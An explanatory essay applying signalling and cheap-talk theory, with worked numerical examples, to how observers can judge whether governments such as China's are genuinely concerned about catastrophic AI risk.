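# Signalling theory and how to judge whether a state is concerned about catastrophic AI risk

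## What observers are trying to find out

Signalling theory is the study of how people use what someone says and does to judge traits they cannot observe. Economists built formal models of it to explain how employers judge job applicants, and scholars of international relations use it to ask when one state should believe another's threats and promises. The same problem now arises when governments say that advanced AI could lead to catastrophe, because outsiders cannot observe whether they mean it. Catastrophe here means mass death or a lasting loss of human control, whether through misuse or through AI systems acting on their own.

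Most of the argument is about China. In its memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), MIRI, an American nonprofit that works on AI risk, collects official Chinese statements, including a call by Xi Jinping to "forestall loss of control", and treats them as evidence that China wants to coordinate. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) also supports dialogue, but warns that the Communist Party's aims for AI tightly constrain Chinese companies and scientists. The choice between these readings matters for policy, because a government that wrongly believes its rival is worried may limit its own AI and slow down alone. If it wrongly dismisses a worried rival, it loses an agreement that both sides wanted.

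### Private information and the reasons to disguise it

Private information is what one side knows and the other does not. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states don't simply share it, even when a misunderstanding may lead to war. He argued that they have incentives to misrepresent what they know. A state wants to avoid fighting but also wants good terms, so it can gain by exaggerating its willingness to fight if this deters a challenger or wins a concession. It can also gain by hiding its strength or resolve, for instance when disclosure would spoil a surprise attack or make it look like the aggressor.

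His example is July 1914. Germany had secretly endorsed Austria's plans to crush Serbia, and on 21 July the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. This was a fair description of what Russia would do, but it had little effect in Berlin because German leaders knew that Russia would have had reason to say the same thing if it were bluffing. Three days before the warning, the German state secretary, Jagow, had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Quek (2020) makes the general point in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* that a person cannot credibly convey private information to people who know that she has an incentive to bluff.

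Fearon was writing about war, but states plausibly have similar incentives over AI. A state may want to look more worried than it is, because talk of catastrophe can earn it a place in writing international rules, make a rival look reckless, or persuade a competitor that is ahead to slow down. It may also want to look less worried. A frightened government will concede more to reach an agreement, so a rival that knows it is frightened can hold out for better terms. Public alarm may also deter investors or undercut a national campaign to adopt AI. Observers therefore cannot correct for insincerity just by discounting every expression of alarm, since a state that says little may be hiding its concern.

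### Type, sender and receiver

Game theorists call the hidden trait a type. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) describes a basic model with two players, a sender and a receiver. The sender knows its own type and chooses a signal. The receiver observes the signal but not the type, then takes an action that affects them both. In the best-known application, by the economist Michael Spence, the sender is a worker, the type is her productivity, the signal is her education, and the receiver is an employer who decides what wage to offer.

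With AI, the sender is a government and the receiver is usually another government, which must decide whether to negotiate, restrain its own developers or press ahead. A signal is a statement or act that the sender chooses at least partly to change what others believe about its type. Two types are enough for most purposes: a concerned state, which would give up something it values to reduce catastrophic AI risk, and an unconcerned state, which would not. This is a considerable simplification, because real governments' concern varies by degree, and a government that would accept slower growth for safety might still refuse to give up a military lead.

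The standard models also assume that a state's type stays the same. Patell and Guest (2026) question this assumption in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States might reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Decision-makers leave office, and those who stay change their minds. This alone can make a signal fail, even if it would be credible from a state with fixed aims. Patell and Guest add that a state's conduct today may be a poor guide to its conduct after AI has made it far more powerful than its neighbours.

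### Three traits inside "concern"

A state's "concern" about catastrophic AI risk can mean that it believes the risk is real, that it ranks the risk above rival aims such as growth or winning a race, or that it is willing to cooperate with other states against the risk. The definition of a concerned state uses the second meaning, because it is based on what the state would give up. A government that ranks the risk highly presumably believes in it, but a government can believe in the risk without ranking it highly.

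Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that since the release of the DeepSeek-R1 model in January 2025, China has pushed harder to use AI for economic growth and has also talked more concretely about catastrophic risks. These are consistent, because a government can think the danger is real and still judge that falling behind is worse. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a 2025 commentary, concluded that Chinese policy put development and growth ahead of frontier AI safety. That ranking leaves open what Chinese leaders believe about the risks.

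A state's willingness to cooperate can vary independently of the other two traits. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, sees the American and Chinese governments increasingly treating AI safety as a strategic issue while their mistrust of each other grows. A state that fears AI may refuse inspectors because it fears a rival armed with AI even more. Another state might think the risk of catastrophe is exaggerated but still gladly join negotiations, because the proposed limits would bind a competitor that is ahead of it.

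One act may therefore be evidence of one trait but not the others. If a government makes its developers test new models for help with biological weapons, and accepts months of delay as a result, that is good evidence of belief and some evidence of ranking, but almost none of cooperation. Regular talks with a rival suggest some openness to cooperation, but they require little sacrifice, so they are weak evidence of ranking. A government that funds research on controlling AI systems may believe in the risk, or it may just want products that work. Even if MIRI is right to infer from official statements that China is willing to coordinate, that does not settle whether Beijing would slow its own companies.

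An observer also has to check that an act concerns catastrophic risk. China Media Project argues that the Chinese state's idea of AI safety differs in important ways from that of freer societies. A state can label a rule about what chatbots may say on politics a safety measure, but such a rule is not evidence that the state worries about losing control of AI.

One response is to stop trying to read intentions. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a 2026 commentary carried by Tsinghua CISS, Dong argues that the most useful next step is to build technical checks that work even when trust is scarce, so that safety depends on mechanisms that make deception harder and more costly. Where such checks exist, an observer needs to know less about a state's type. However, the checks are at an early stage, and a government must first agree to build them and submit to them, which is a willingness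 that observers can't see directly either.

### Whose act counts as the state's

The models treat the sender as a single actor. Fearon acknowledged this about his own theory, saying that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would be a more accurate name for it. In practice, presidents, ministries, advisers, state laboratories and private firms all make statements about AI, and they do not always agree.

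The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025 as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, shows how hard it can be to judge a state's concern. AI Frontiers describes a coalition of existing institutions with its address at Tsinghua University. Its leading figures include a former vice minister of foreign affairs and an adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. Its tie to the government was ambiguous, although an official of the national planning agency had publicly confirmed state backing. A warning from such a body shows what some well-connected experts think, and that the government is content for them to say it to foreigners. It is much weaker evidence of what the leadership would sacrifice. Statements from people who can commit state money or change the law deserve more weight, though a foreign ministry may still promise what an industry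 ministry will not carry out.

Private firms complicate matters further because they lead much of the innovation in AI and their motives may diverge from those of their home state, as CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, points out in a brief on signalling and AI. A company's safety pledge is therefore mainly evidence about the company. It is also evidence about the state if the government ordered or paid for it, and weaker evidence if the government could have stopped it and had reason to, but let it go ahead. Given the constraints that China Media Project describes, the more tightly the Party controls a firm, the more the firm's pledge reflects what the state wants and the less it shows what the firm's own scientists think.

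Receivers may not draw these lines carefully. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts responded to AlphaGo, the program that achieved superhuman play at the board game Go. Its developer, DeepMind, belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and the analysts consistently treated DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. There was some basis for this, because governments do buy from such firms. Patell and Guest note recent Pentagon awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. But companies can send a different message from the one their government intends. CSET advises that compatible messages from public and private leaders make a commitment more credible.

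### Signals and indices

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished two kinds of evidence about a state, signals and indices. According to Snyder's 2000 profile, *Robert Jervis*, signals are indications of intent that an actor can produce cheaply, while indices are evidence about its likely behaviour that is too costly, or too integral to the actor, to fake.

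Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, borrowed Jervis's terms and defined them more strictly. An index is an observable attribute that a job applicant cannot alter, such as age, while a signal is one that she can, such as education. Jervis's version suits states better, because a government can alter almost everything about itself. For states, then, an index is evidence they cannot easily manipulate. An act that requires sacrifice can still be a signal if the state takes it in order to be seen, and the sacrifice gives it some of the reliability of an index.

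A government's speech about catastrophic AI risk is a signal, while the number of engineers its testing body employs, and whether that body's reports ever delay a product, are closer to indices. AI Frontiers used evidence of this second kind when it noted that the Chinese association had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. Military analysts reason similarly. Yarhi-Milo, who studies how states judge their adversaries' intentions, describes the view that a unilateral arms cut is credible evidence because it changes what the state can do.

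*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) makes a related distinction for AI developers, between "natural" signals that organisations give off in their ordinary work and "artificial" ones such as agreeing to an audit. Natural signals are attractive as evidence because nobody produced them for the observer, but this may change. Once a government learns that foreigners count the staff of its safety institute, it can hire more staff without giving them any work. According to Snyder, Jervis examined the manipulation of indices as well as the use of signals. Indices are best treated as only temporarily harder to fake than signals.

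### How evidence should move belief

How strongly evidence suggests that a state is concerned depends on how much more likely concerned states are than unconcerned ones to produce it. Bayes' rule gives the exact calculation, and Sobel's model applies it to signals. The receiver starts with a prior probability for each type of sender, multiplies it by the probability that this type would send the signal, and divides by the overall probability of seeing the signal.

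In a hypothetical example, an observer starts out 40% sure that a state is concerned about catastrophic AI risk. The state then signs an international declaration on AI risk, which 95% of concerned states and 90% of unconcerned states would sign. The chance that a state is concerned and signs is 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38. The chance that it is unconcerned and signs is 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54. After the signature, the observer's estimate that the state is concerned should rise by only about one percentage point, to 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.54), or about 41%.

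Suppose the state takes a measure that only 50% of concerned states and 10% of unconcerned states would take, perhaps a binding rule that delays its own leading firms. The probability that the state is concerned becomes 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.06), or about 77%.

| What the observer sees | Concerned states that would do this | Unconcerned states that would do this | Belief, starting from 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
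| Signs the declaration | 95% | 90% | 41% |
| Declines to sign | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| Takes the measure | 50% | 10% | 77% |
| Does not take the measure | 50% | 90% | 27% |

If the state could have taken the measure and did not, the observer's belief that it is concerned should fall, but only to about 27%, because half of all concerned states would not have taken it either. This inference works only if the observer would have noticed the measure, which is doubtful when governments keep some of their AI policy secret. Signing the declaration is almost no evidence of concern, though refusing to sign should lower the observer's belief somewhat.

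Ten such declarations would raise belief from 40% to about 53% if each were independent evidence, still far less than the one measure does. They are unlikely to be independent, because whatever led an unconcerned state to sign one would probably lead it to sign the rest.

Reasonable observers can see the same act and still disagree because they started with different estimates. The measure should move an observer who saw a 10% chance that the state was concerned to about 36%, and one who started at 70% to about 92%. Observers can also disagree about what an unconcerned state would do. A sceptic who starts at 40%, and thinks that 40% of unconcerned states would take the measure anyway, say because it tightens control over domestic firms, should move only to about 45%. Much of the dispute over China is plausibly about what an unconcerned state would do, and more examples of Chinese action will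 not resolve it unless the two sides can agree on what else might explain them.

An estimate can also become outdated because a state's leaders may change. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that new leaders take over, and a 40% chance, the original probability, that they would be concerned. The 77% then drops to about 70%, even without any new action by the state.

The percentages are hard to find. Spence's employer hires repeatedly, learns afterwards how productive each worker was, and corrects his expectations. Observers of AI policy have only a handful of states to look at and seldom learn later which were sincere. They have to estimate the percentages largely by asking what each type of state would lose and gain from an act, because those losses and gains lead the types to act alike or differently.

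## Separating and pooling equilibria

Signalling games let an observer calculate, rather than guess, how often each type of state would take an act, given what that type would gain and lose by it. They also show why the same act can be strong evidence in one situation and worthless in another.

### Spence's job market

In Spence's example, a Group I worker produces 1 unit of value for an employer, and a Group II worker produces 2. The employer sees only a worker's education, which doesn't increase what the worker produces. Education matters only because y units of it cost a Group I worker y, in money and effort, and a Group II worker y/2.

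Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least y* units of education is in Group II. He pays those applicants 2 and everyone else 1. Workers will then choose either no education or exactly y*, because any other amount costs more without raising the wage. Group I workers choose none if 1 is more than 2 − y*, so y* must exceed 1. Group II workers choose y* if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1, so y* must be below 2. If y* is 1.5, studying would leave a Group I worker with 0.5 and a Group II worker with 1.25, compared with 1 for either if they don't study. The employer later sees how productive his workers are, which confirms his belief, so he keeps it.

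This outcome is an equilibrium because nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour, and the employer's beliefs match what each group does. It is a separating equilibrium because the groups choose differently, so their choices reveal their types. In a pooling equilibrium, every type makes the same choice and the receiver learns nothing from it. Kreps and Sobel (1994), in *Signalling*, note that there are also cases in between, called semi-separating equilibria, where, for instance, one type sometimes imitates the other.

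The sorting works only because education costs Group II less. If it cost everyone y, all workers would face the same choice, and the employer could not use education to tell the groups apart. Spence shows that all workers might still get y* units, because the employer would treat anyone without them as Group I. Raising the cost equally for everyone would not make education informative. A signal also need not be naturally connected to the trait it signals. Sobel explains that a firm can advertise its quality by burning money, provided that extra spending is less of a burden for firms with better products.

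A difference in cost is necessary for separation but not sufficient. Spence imagines that workers can buy only one unit of education or three. Three units cost a Group II worker more than she would gain from the higher wage, and one unit costs too little to distinguish her from Group I. A government could be in a similar position if its only options were to sign a declaration, which any state could do, or to halt AI training altogether, which even a concerned state might be unwilling to do.

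### A testing rule as the signal

In an invented example, a government can pass a binding rule that makes developers test new AI models for catastrophic risks before releasing them. The rule costs any state 6 units in delay and lost revenue. A concerned state values the extra safety at 4, so its net cost is 2. An unconcerned state places no value on the extra safety, so its net cost is 6. Foreign observers initially believe there is a 40% chance that the state is concerned.

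Whether or not the state passes the rule, it receives a reward equal to B times the probability that observers then assign to its being concerned. B is the value to the state of having observers certain of its concern, which might bring foreign investment or persuade a rival to slow down. If B is 5 and observers end up 60% sure, the reward is 3.

Suppose B is 5 and only a concerned state acts. Observers will then be certain that a state with the rule is concerned and that a state without it is not. A concerned state gets 5 − 2 = 3 by acting and 0 by doing nothing. An unconcerned state gets 0 by doing nothing and would get 5 − 6 = −1 by acting. Neither type gains by switching, so this is a separating equilibrium.

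The same check works for any B between 2 and 6. The width of that range, 4, is the difference between the two types' costs. If the concerned state placed no value on the extra safety, both types would face a cost of 6, and no value of B would reliably separate them. The same would be true if both costs were 60. The relevant quantity for observers is therefore how much more a measure would have cost an unconcerned state, not just how much it cost the state that adopted it.

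### When a reputation for concern is worth more

If B rises to 10 and observers take the rule as proof of concern, an unconcerned state would get 10 − 6 = 4 by copying and 0 by doing nothing, so it would copy. But if every unconcerned state copied, observers' belief that a state with the rule is concerned would stay at 40%, the reward would be only 4, and copying would yield 4 − 6 = −2. In equilibrium, unconcerned states therefore copy just often enough that copying yields 0, the same as doing nothing. This requires a reward of 6, and so a belief of 60%.

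If an unconcerned state copies with probability x, Bayes' rule puts the belief that a state is concerned, once it has acted, at 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6x). This equals 0.6 when x is about 0.44. A concerned state still acts, because it gets 6 − 2 = 4. The 44% can stand for the share of unconcerned governments that lose slightly less by copying than the others do, so no government has to choose at random.

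With these costs, unconcerned states copy at a rate of (B − 6)/9 when B is between 6 and 15, and all of them copy when B is 15 or more. If B is 20 and both types adopt the rule, observers still put the probability that a state is concerned at 0.4, so the reward is 8. After costs, a concerned state is left with 6 and an unconcerned state with 2. Neither type gains by dropping the rule if observers would be at most 10% sure that a state without it was concerned.

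| Net cost to concerned / unconcerned state | B | Concerned state | Unconcerned state | Belief after the rule | Belief after no rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 / 6 | 5 | Acts | Does not act | 1 | 0 |
| 2 / 6 | 10 | Acts | Acts 44% of the time | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2 / 6 | 20 | Acts | Acts | 0.4 | At most 0.1, though no state tests it |
| 12 / 16 | 5 | Does not act | Does not act | No state acts | 0.4 |

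The more a state gains from a reputation for concern about catastrophic AI risk, the less observers can learn from actions that show concern. A government that offers a rival large concessions for showing concern therefore also gives an unconcerned rival more reason to fake it. If every state adopts a testing rule, the rule may still make AI safer, since tests can catch a dangerous model whatever the government's motives, but adopting it is no longer evidence of those motives.

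At B = 20, both types would be better off if no state passed the rule and observers kept their original belief, because each would then get 8. Both groups of workers in Spence's model can likewise be worse off when education sorts them perfectly than when nobody studies. If half of the workers are in Group II and nobody studies, the employer pays everyone 1.5. In every separating equilibrium, Group I gets 1 and Group II gets less than 1.5 after subtracting the cost of its education.

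Pooling on the rule also becomes fragile if observers must spend resources to check that a state enforces it. *Lecture 3* (Wolitzky, 2024) describes a model by Denti in which the receiver must spend resources to see the signal. If every type sends the signal, the receiver has no reason to look, and the type that finds sending it hardest stops doing so. Similarly, if every government had a testing rule, foreigners might stop checking the test reports, and an unconcerned government could then keep the rule but skip the tests. In Denti's model, this cheating becomes rare as the resources needed to check approach zero.

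Changes other than an increase in B can also encourage copying. Suppose that B is 5 but the rule also gives the state more control over its domestic firms, and both types value that control at 3. The unconcerned state's net cost falls from 6 to 3, and it again copies about 44% of the time, leaving belief at 0.6. Spence made the equivalent point about education, which may stop working as a signal if it is so productive that everyone invests heavily in it.

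### When a race makes the rule too expensive

A race could make the same tests much more costly, because each month of delay helps a competitor. Suppose the rule costs any state 16 rather than 6, while a concerned state still values the safety at 4. The net cost is then 12 for a concerned state and 16 for an unconcerned one. At B = 5, even a perfect reputation is worth less than either cost, so neither type acts and belief stays at 0.4.

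With costs of 2 and 6, an observer in the separating equilibrium could conclude that a state without the rule was unconcerned. If the costs are 12 and 16, the observer should conclude nothing from the same behaviour, even though a concerned state cares about safety as much as before. An observer who overlooked the change in costs would wrongly judge every concerned state in the race to be unconcerned.

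Spence noticed a version of this in credit markets. Borrowers could buy a house to impress a lender, but they don't, because the house would cost far more than they would gain. Since borrowers don't buy houses to influence lenders, house ownership stops working as a signal, though a lender can still learn something from it.

Higher costs can also make an act more informative when a state does take it. At B = 20, with costs of 12 and 16, there is an equilibrium in which a concerned state acts and an unconcerned state copies it only about 17% of the time. Observers who see the act then put the probability that the state is concerned at 0.8, compared with 0.4 at the lower costs. A testing rule that a state adopts during a race may therefore deserve more weight than the same rule adopted in calmer times, even if a race makes such rules rarer. However, there is also a stable outcome at these values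 in which no state acts, so observers can't count on seeing the rule.

A race might also reduce the difference in costs. If much of the danger comes from rivals' AI systems, a rule that binds only a state's own developers may add little safety. If a concerned state valued that safety at 1 instead of 4, the rule would cost it 15, compared with 16 for an unconcerned state. Only values of B between 15 and 16 would then separate the types completely. A rule that took effect only when rivals adopted it too would lessen this problem, because it would give a concerned state more safety.

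### Why several equilibria can coexist

Some cases in the table have more than one equilibrium. At B = 5, with costs of 2 and 6, there is also an equilibrium in which neither type passes the rule. Observers' belief that the state is concerned stays at 0.4, so each type gets 5 × 0.4 = 2. A concerned state would gain by passing the rule only if this made observers more than 80% sure of its concern, because at 80% it would get 5 × 0.8 − 2 = 2, the same as if it did nothing. If it expects them to remain more doubtful than that, perhaps because they suspect the rule is a way to control domestic firms, it does nothing.

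Bayes' rule cannot correct the observers' doubts here, because it does not constrain beliefs about acts that no type takes. The receiver can therefore hold a wide range of beliefs about an unexpected act. Cho and Kreps (1987), in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*, identified this freedom as the reason signalling games usually have many equilibria. Some of these beliefs deter the sender from trying the act, and Spence points out that nothing then happens to prove them wrong. Observers who would dismiss any Chinese testing rule as theatre might therefore never see the rule that would change their minds.

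Cho and Kreps proposed a test, the intuitive criterion, for rejecting some of these equilibria. An observer who sees an unexpected act works out which types could possibly gain from it, compared with their payoffs in the supposed equilibrium. In the example, an unconcerned state gets 2 by doing nothing. If it adopted the rule, it would get only 5 − 6 = −1, even if everyone became convinced that it was concerned. It has no reason to adopt the rule whatever observers conclude, so observers who see the rule should assign zero probability to the state being unconcerned.

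Only the concerned state remains, so observers who see the act should assign probability 1 to the state being concerned. The concerned state would then get 5 − 2 = 3 by acting, more than the 2 it gets by doing nothing, so it should act, and pooling on inaction fails the test. Wolitzky describes the reasoning as an implicit speech by the sender. Here the government would be telling observers to believe it is concerned, because an unconcerned government would lose by passing the rule even if observers believed it was concerned.

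The criterion rules out less when B is larger. At B = 20, an unconcerned state gets 8 if neither type acts, but would get 14 if passing the rule convinced everyone that it was concerned. Because it could gain from acting, observers cannot exclude it, and the criterion allows pooling on inaction. For such cases theorists have a stricter condition, D1, which according to Sobel requires observers to attribute an unexpected act to the types with the most to gain from it. A concerned state gains from acting once observers' belief that it is concerned exceeds 0.5, while an unconcerned state gains only once that belief exceeds 0.7. Observers who follow D1 should therefore attribute the first rule they see to a concerned state. Once they do, both types want to pass the rule, which leads to the outcome in the table, where observers learn nothing from it.

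The outcome also depends on observers' starting beliefs. If they are already 70% sure that a state is concerned and B is 5, doing nothing earns the state 3.5 as long as they keep that belief, while passing the rule could earn it at most 3. Even under the intuitive criterion, a concerned state then has no reason to pass the rule. A government with a good reputation may therefore do nothing, because it would gain too little from removing observers' remaining doubt.

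Kreps and Sobel report a criticism of the reasoning itself, that it treats an equilibrium's payoffs as secure while arguing that the equilibrium will collapse. Wolitzky adds the Stiglitz critique, that if senders can make such speeches, the game should include the speeches and the inferences from them. The criterion is also weaker with three or more types. A moderately concerned state that acted could rule out being taken for an unconcerned one, but it could not count on being taken for a highly concerned one, and the smaller improvement might not justify acting. This is a serious limitation because governments' concern varies by degree. The criterion is best treated as a reason to doubt some equilibria, not as a prediction of what governments will do.

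### What an outside observer would have to know

To tell which equilibrium holds, an observer would need to know how much each type of state would lose by the act, how much a reputation for concern is worth to the state, what foreign governments believed beforehand, and how the state expects them to interpret acts they have not yet seen. An outsider seldom knows any of these well. A ministry or an industry group may estimate the cost of delay, but the value a government places on safety is part of the hidden trait the observer is trying to infer. The value of the reputation depends on what other governments would offer in return, which they may not have decided.

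The standard models assume away much of this difficulty. In the game that Kreps and Sobel describe, the receiver's starting beliefs are common knowledge, meaning that the sender knows them, the receiver knows that the sender knows them, and so on. Patell and Guest's models of American restraint also give both states the same starting belief, and they represent the payoffs with letters rather than estimates. The testing-rule example further assumes that both types value a good reputation equally, although a state that planned to exploit others' trust might value it more. These simplifications are sensible for studying the logic, but they leave an observer without numbers to use for Beijing or Washington.

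The number of states that act is only weak evidence of which equilibrium holds. In the example, 40% of states would act at B = 5, two-thirds at B = 10 and all of them at B = 20. Suppose that three out of four comparable states pass a testing rule. If they decided independently, the chance of this would be about 15% at B = 5 and 40% at B = 10. The count therefore favours B = 10 over B = 5 by a factor of only about 2.6, and B = 20 could also fit if one state faced unusually high costs. Real states also copy one another and face different costs, which makes the count even less informative.

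Observers may not apply the same standard to each state. Spence considers men and women with the same mix of productivity and the same costs of education. An employer who can see an applicant's sex might require 1.1 units of education from men and 1.9 from women before paying the higher wage. Both standards are self-confirming, because only the more productive workers in each group meet them. Likewise, foreign governments could accept a modest testing rule as proof of British concern while demanding a much harsher one from China, and experience might never show them that the difference was arbitrary. Different standards are justified only if the costs or gains differ between states, for example because one government gains more domestic control from the rule.

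Even without exact figures, an observer can look for actions a state takes when a good reputation would gain it little. A very concerned state, which valued the safety at 7 when the rule cost 6, would pass the rule with no foreign audience, and an unconcerned state would not. Tests that a government ordered quietly and foreigners discovered only later would therefore be better evidence than the same tests announced just before a summit. The observer would still have to check that the government had no other use for the tests, such as finding out what its own companies could do.

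## Cheap talk

Much of the evidence about governments' concern consists of speeches and declarations. Giving a speech about catastrophic AI risk requires almost no sacrifice from a state, whether or not it is concerned, so speeches can't distinguish the two types of state as education distinguishes workers in Spence's model. But Spence also assumed that every worker wants the same thing from the employer, a high wage. When types want different things from the listener, their statements can distinguish them even if making those statements requires no sacrifice.

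*Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) defines cheap talk as communication that is costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. Most speeches about AI risk fit this definition, but test results that others can check and public promises that carry a penalty if broken do not. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) points out that "cheap" means only that words do not directly affect anyone's payoff. They still matter if the listener acts on them, and a misinformed listener may do something that hurts the speaker too.

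### When a speaker has no reason to lie

In Farrell and Rabin's example, a firm can give Sally a demanding job or an undemanding one. She knows her own ability, while the firm thinks high and low ability equally likely. An able Sally gets 2 from the demanding job and 0 from the undemanding one, which bores her. A less able Sally gets 0 from the demanding job and 1 from the undemanding one. She can simply tell the firm her ability, because lying would get her the job that is worse for her. But if the demanding job pays so well that a less able Sally also gets 2 from it, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, and the firm will learn nothing from what she says.

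A state's claim to be concerned about AI risk is more credible when being believed would bring it obligations than when it would bring only benefits. Suppose that a rival would respond to signs of concern by proposing binding limits on both countries' AI, worth 3 to a concerned state and −2 to an unconcerned one. Only a concerned state would want the rival to believe it, so its claim is good evidence of concern. If the rival would instead slow down alone, both types would gain, so both would claim to be concerned. Obligations add credibility only if they are hard to evade, because an unconcerned state that expects to cheat on the limits has little to lose by asking for them.

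### Babbling

In a babbling equilibrium, the speaker's words bear no relation to its type and the listener ignores them. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, because the words give the listener no information and the speaker cannot influence a listener who ignores them. Every cheap-talk game has such an equilibrium (Wolitzky 2024, *Lecture 4*). Some games have no other kind, for instance when the speaker's and listener's interests are directly opposed.

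An observer who dismisses everything governments say about AI is therefore consistent, but may overlook useful information. Farrell and Rabin call babbling absurd in a case where the speaker has no reason to lie. They argue that people who share a language start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" Governments cannot take a shared language for granted. If Chinese and American officials mean different things by "AI safety", a sincere statement may convey little even when neither side wants to mislead the other.

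### Crawford and Sobel's model

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied speakers who want to mislead the listener by a limited amount. To apply their model to AI, let a state's true concern lie anywhere between 0 and 1, with every level equally likely at the start. The listener hears the state's message and wants to estimate that concern accurately, while the state wants the estimate to exceed its true concern by b, its bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the listener's estimate and the estimate that side wants.

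The state can't credibly report its exact level of concern if b is above zero, meaning it wants to seem more concerned than it is. If b is 0.1 and the listener believes every claim, a state at 0.5 will claim 0.6. If the listener learns to subtract 0.1, the state will claim 0.7, and so on. Farrell and Rabin explain that the state can still be credible if the listener draws only one of a few possible conclusions from what it says. The state may then have no reason to exaggerate, because any exaggeration would raise the listener's estimate further than the state wants.

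At b = 0.1, the state can use two messages, "mildly concerned" if its concern is below 0.3 and "very concerned" if it is above. The listener's best estimate is the midpoint of the range the message indicates, 0.15 or 0.65. A state at 0.25 would like an estimate of 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it says it is mildly concerned. A state at 0.35 would like 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, so it says it is very concerned. The boundary is at 0.3 because a state there would like 0.4, halfway between the two estimates, and is therefore indifferent between the messages.

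Jain and Roy (2026) derive the general rule in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*. A state at any boundary must be indifferent between the messages on either side, which makes each range longer than the one below it by 4b. With N messages, the lowest range then has length 1/N − 2b(N − 1). This length must be positive, so N messages are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is below 1. At b = 0.1, that expression is 0.4 for two messages and 1.2 for three, so the state can use at most two. At b = 0.25, it is exactly 1 for two messages, so only babbling is possible, because wherever the boundary lay, states just below it would gain by sending the stronger message.

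The last column of the table uses Jain and Roy's formula for the listener's expected squared error and compares it with the error under babbling.

| Bias b | Most messages possible | Boundaries | Reduction in the listener's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | None | 100% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (babbling) | None | 0% |

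Strong claims of concern are vaguer than weak ones because they cover a wider range of possible levels of concern. At b = 0.2, the weaker message places a state between 0 and 0.1, while the stronger one places it anywhere between 0.1 and 1. If governments gain from looking worried, an observer should therefore learn a lot from one that plays the danger down and little from one that sounds alarmed. If a government instead wants to look calmer than it is, perhaps to reassure investors, the pattern reverses and an expression of alarm is the more precise message.

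Exaggeration gains the state nothing on average, because the listener allows for it. Wolitzky shows that the state's expected loss equals the listener's plus b², the square of the state's bias, so both prefer the equilibrium with the most messages. Jain and Roy assume that the players reach it, but concede that nothing rules out babbling. Vague diplomacy is therefore only weak evidence of a large bias. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), which uses the cheap-talk model to test language models for honesty, similarly notes that a speaker who uses fewer messages than the maximum may be in a less informative equilibrium.

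### How well the model fits governments

The model applies only if a state can lose by seeming too concerned. In the testing-rule example, a state gained more the more strongly observers believed it was concerned, so both types would have professed as much concern as possible and talk alone would have conveyed nothing. Real governments may not want to go that far, for fear of deterring investors or weakening their position in negotiations.

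Both sides must also know b, which changes with circumstances. Jain and Roy describe a regional manager who advises headquarters on how much factory capacity to build. Good news about demand makes her want more capacity than headquarters does, so her account of local conditions becomes less credible when the market looks strong. A government's b probably also rises just before a summit, so its warnings about AI deserve less weight then.

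Even a state that wants to seem as worried as possible may be credible when it ranks risks. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller wants a sale but doesn't care which good she sells, so she has no reason to lie about which is better. Telling the buyer raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. A government that ranks AI-assisted biological weapons above loss of control may also be telling the truth about that order, provided it gains nothing by putting either risk first. This condition is hard to meet, because a government that wants closer control of its citizens' use of AI has a reason to stress misuse. Wolitzky also doubts that such equilibria are robust, because a small preference for one ranking could determine what an otherwise indifferent speaker says.

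### Why diplomatic talk may be informative

Scholars of diplomacy give several further reasons why governments' words might be informative, one of which is reputation. In *The Might of the Pen* (2002), the political scientist Anne Sartori argued that states often tell the truth because others will disbelieve a state they have caught bluffing, leaving it unable to use diplomacy when it next needs to. A state may therefore concede a dispute it cares little about so that others will believe it in a dispute that matters more. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) summarises a related model by Olszewski, in which some speakers always tell the truth and the rest want to pass for them. If the rest want this strongly enough, they reveal everything they know.

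Reputation keeps a state honest only if others have a fair chance of discovering a lie and the state values being believed later. If a lie gains the state 1 unit today and others have a 5% chance of exposing it, the state must value its reputation at more than 20 units to be deterred. Events in a military crisis can expose a bluff within weeks. A state's claim to fear losing control of AI may never be tested in this way, because a government that does nothing about the danger can always say that the time was not right. Reputation is a better reason to believe specific claims, such as that a government has tested a particular model or will publish an incident report by June. It also restrains a state less if the state expects AI to make it dominant. Patell and Guest note that states usually hold one another to account in later dealings, but a dominant state might not need its rivals' trust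 again.

Robert Trager argues in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010) that a state takes a risk when it threatens a rival, even privately. The threat may convince the rival that the state is hostile, and the rival may then arm, seek allies or attack first. A state that cared little about the issue would not take that risk, so the threat is evidence that the state cares. This inference holds only if the rival's expected reaction is bad enough to outweigh whatever an unconcerned state would gain by making the threat.

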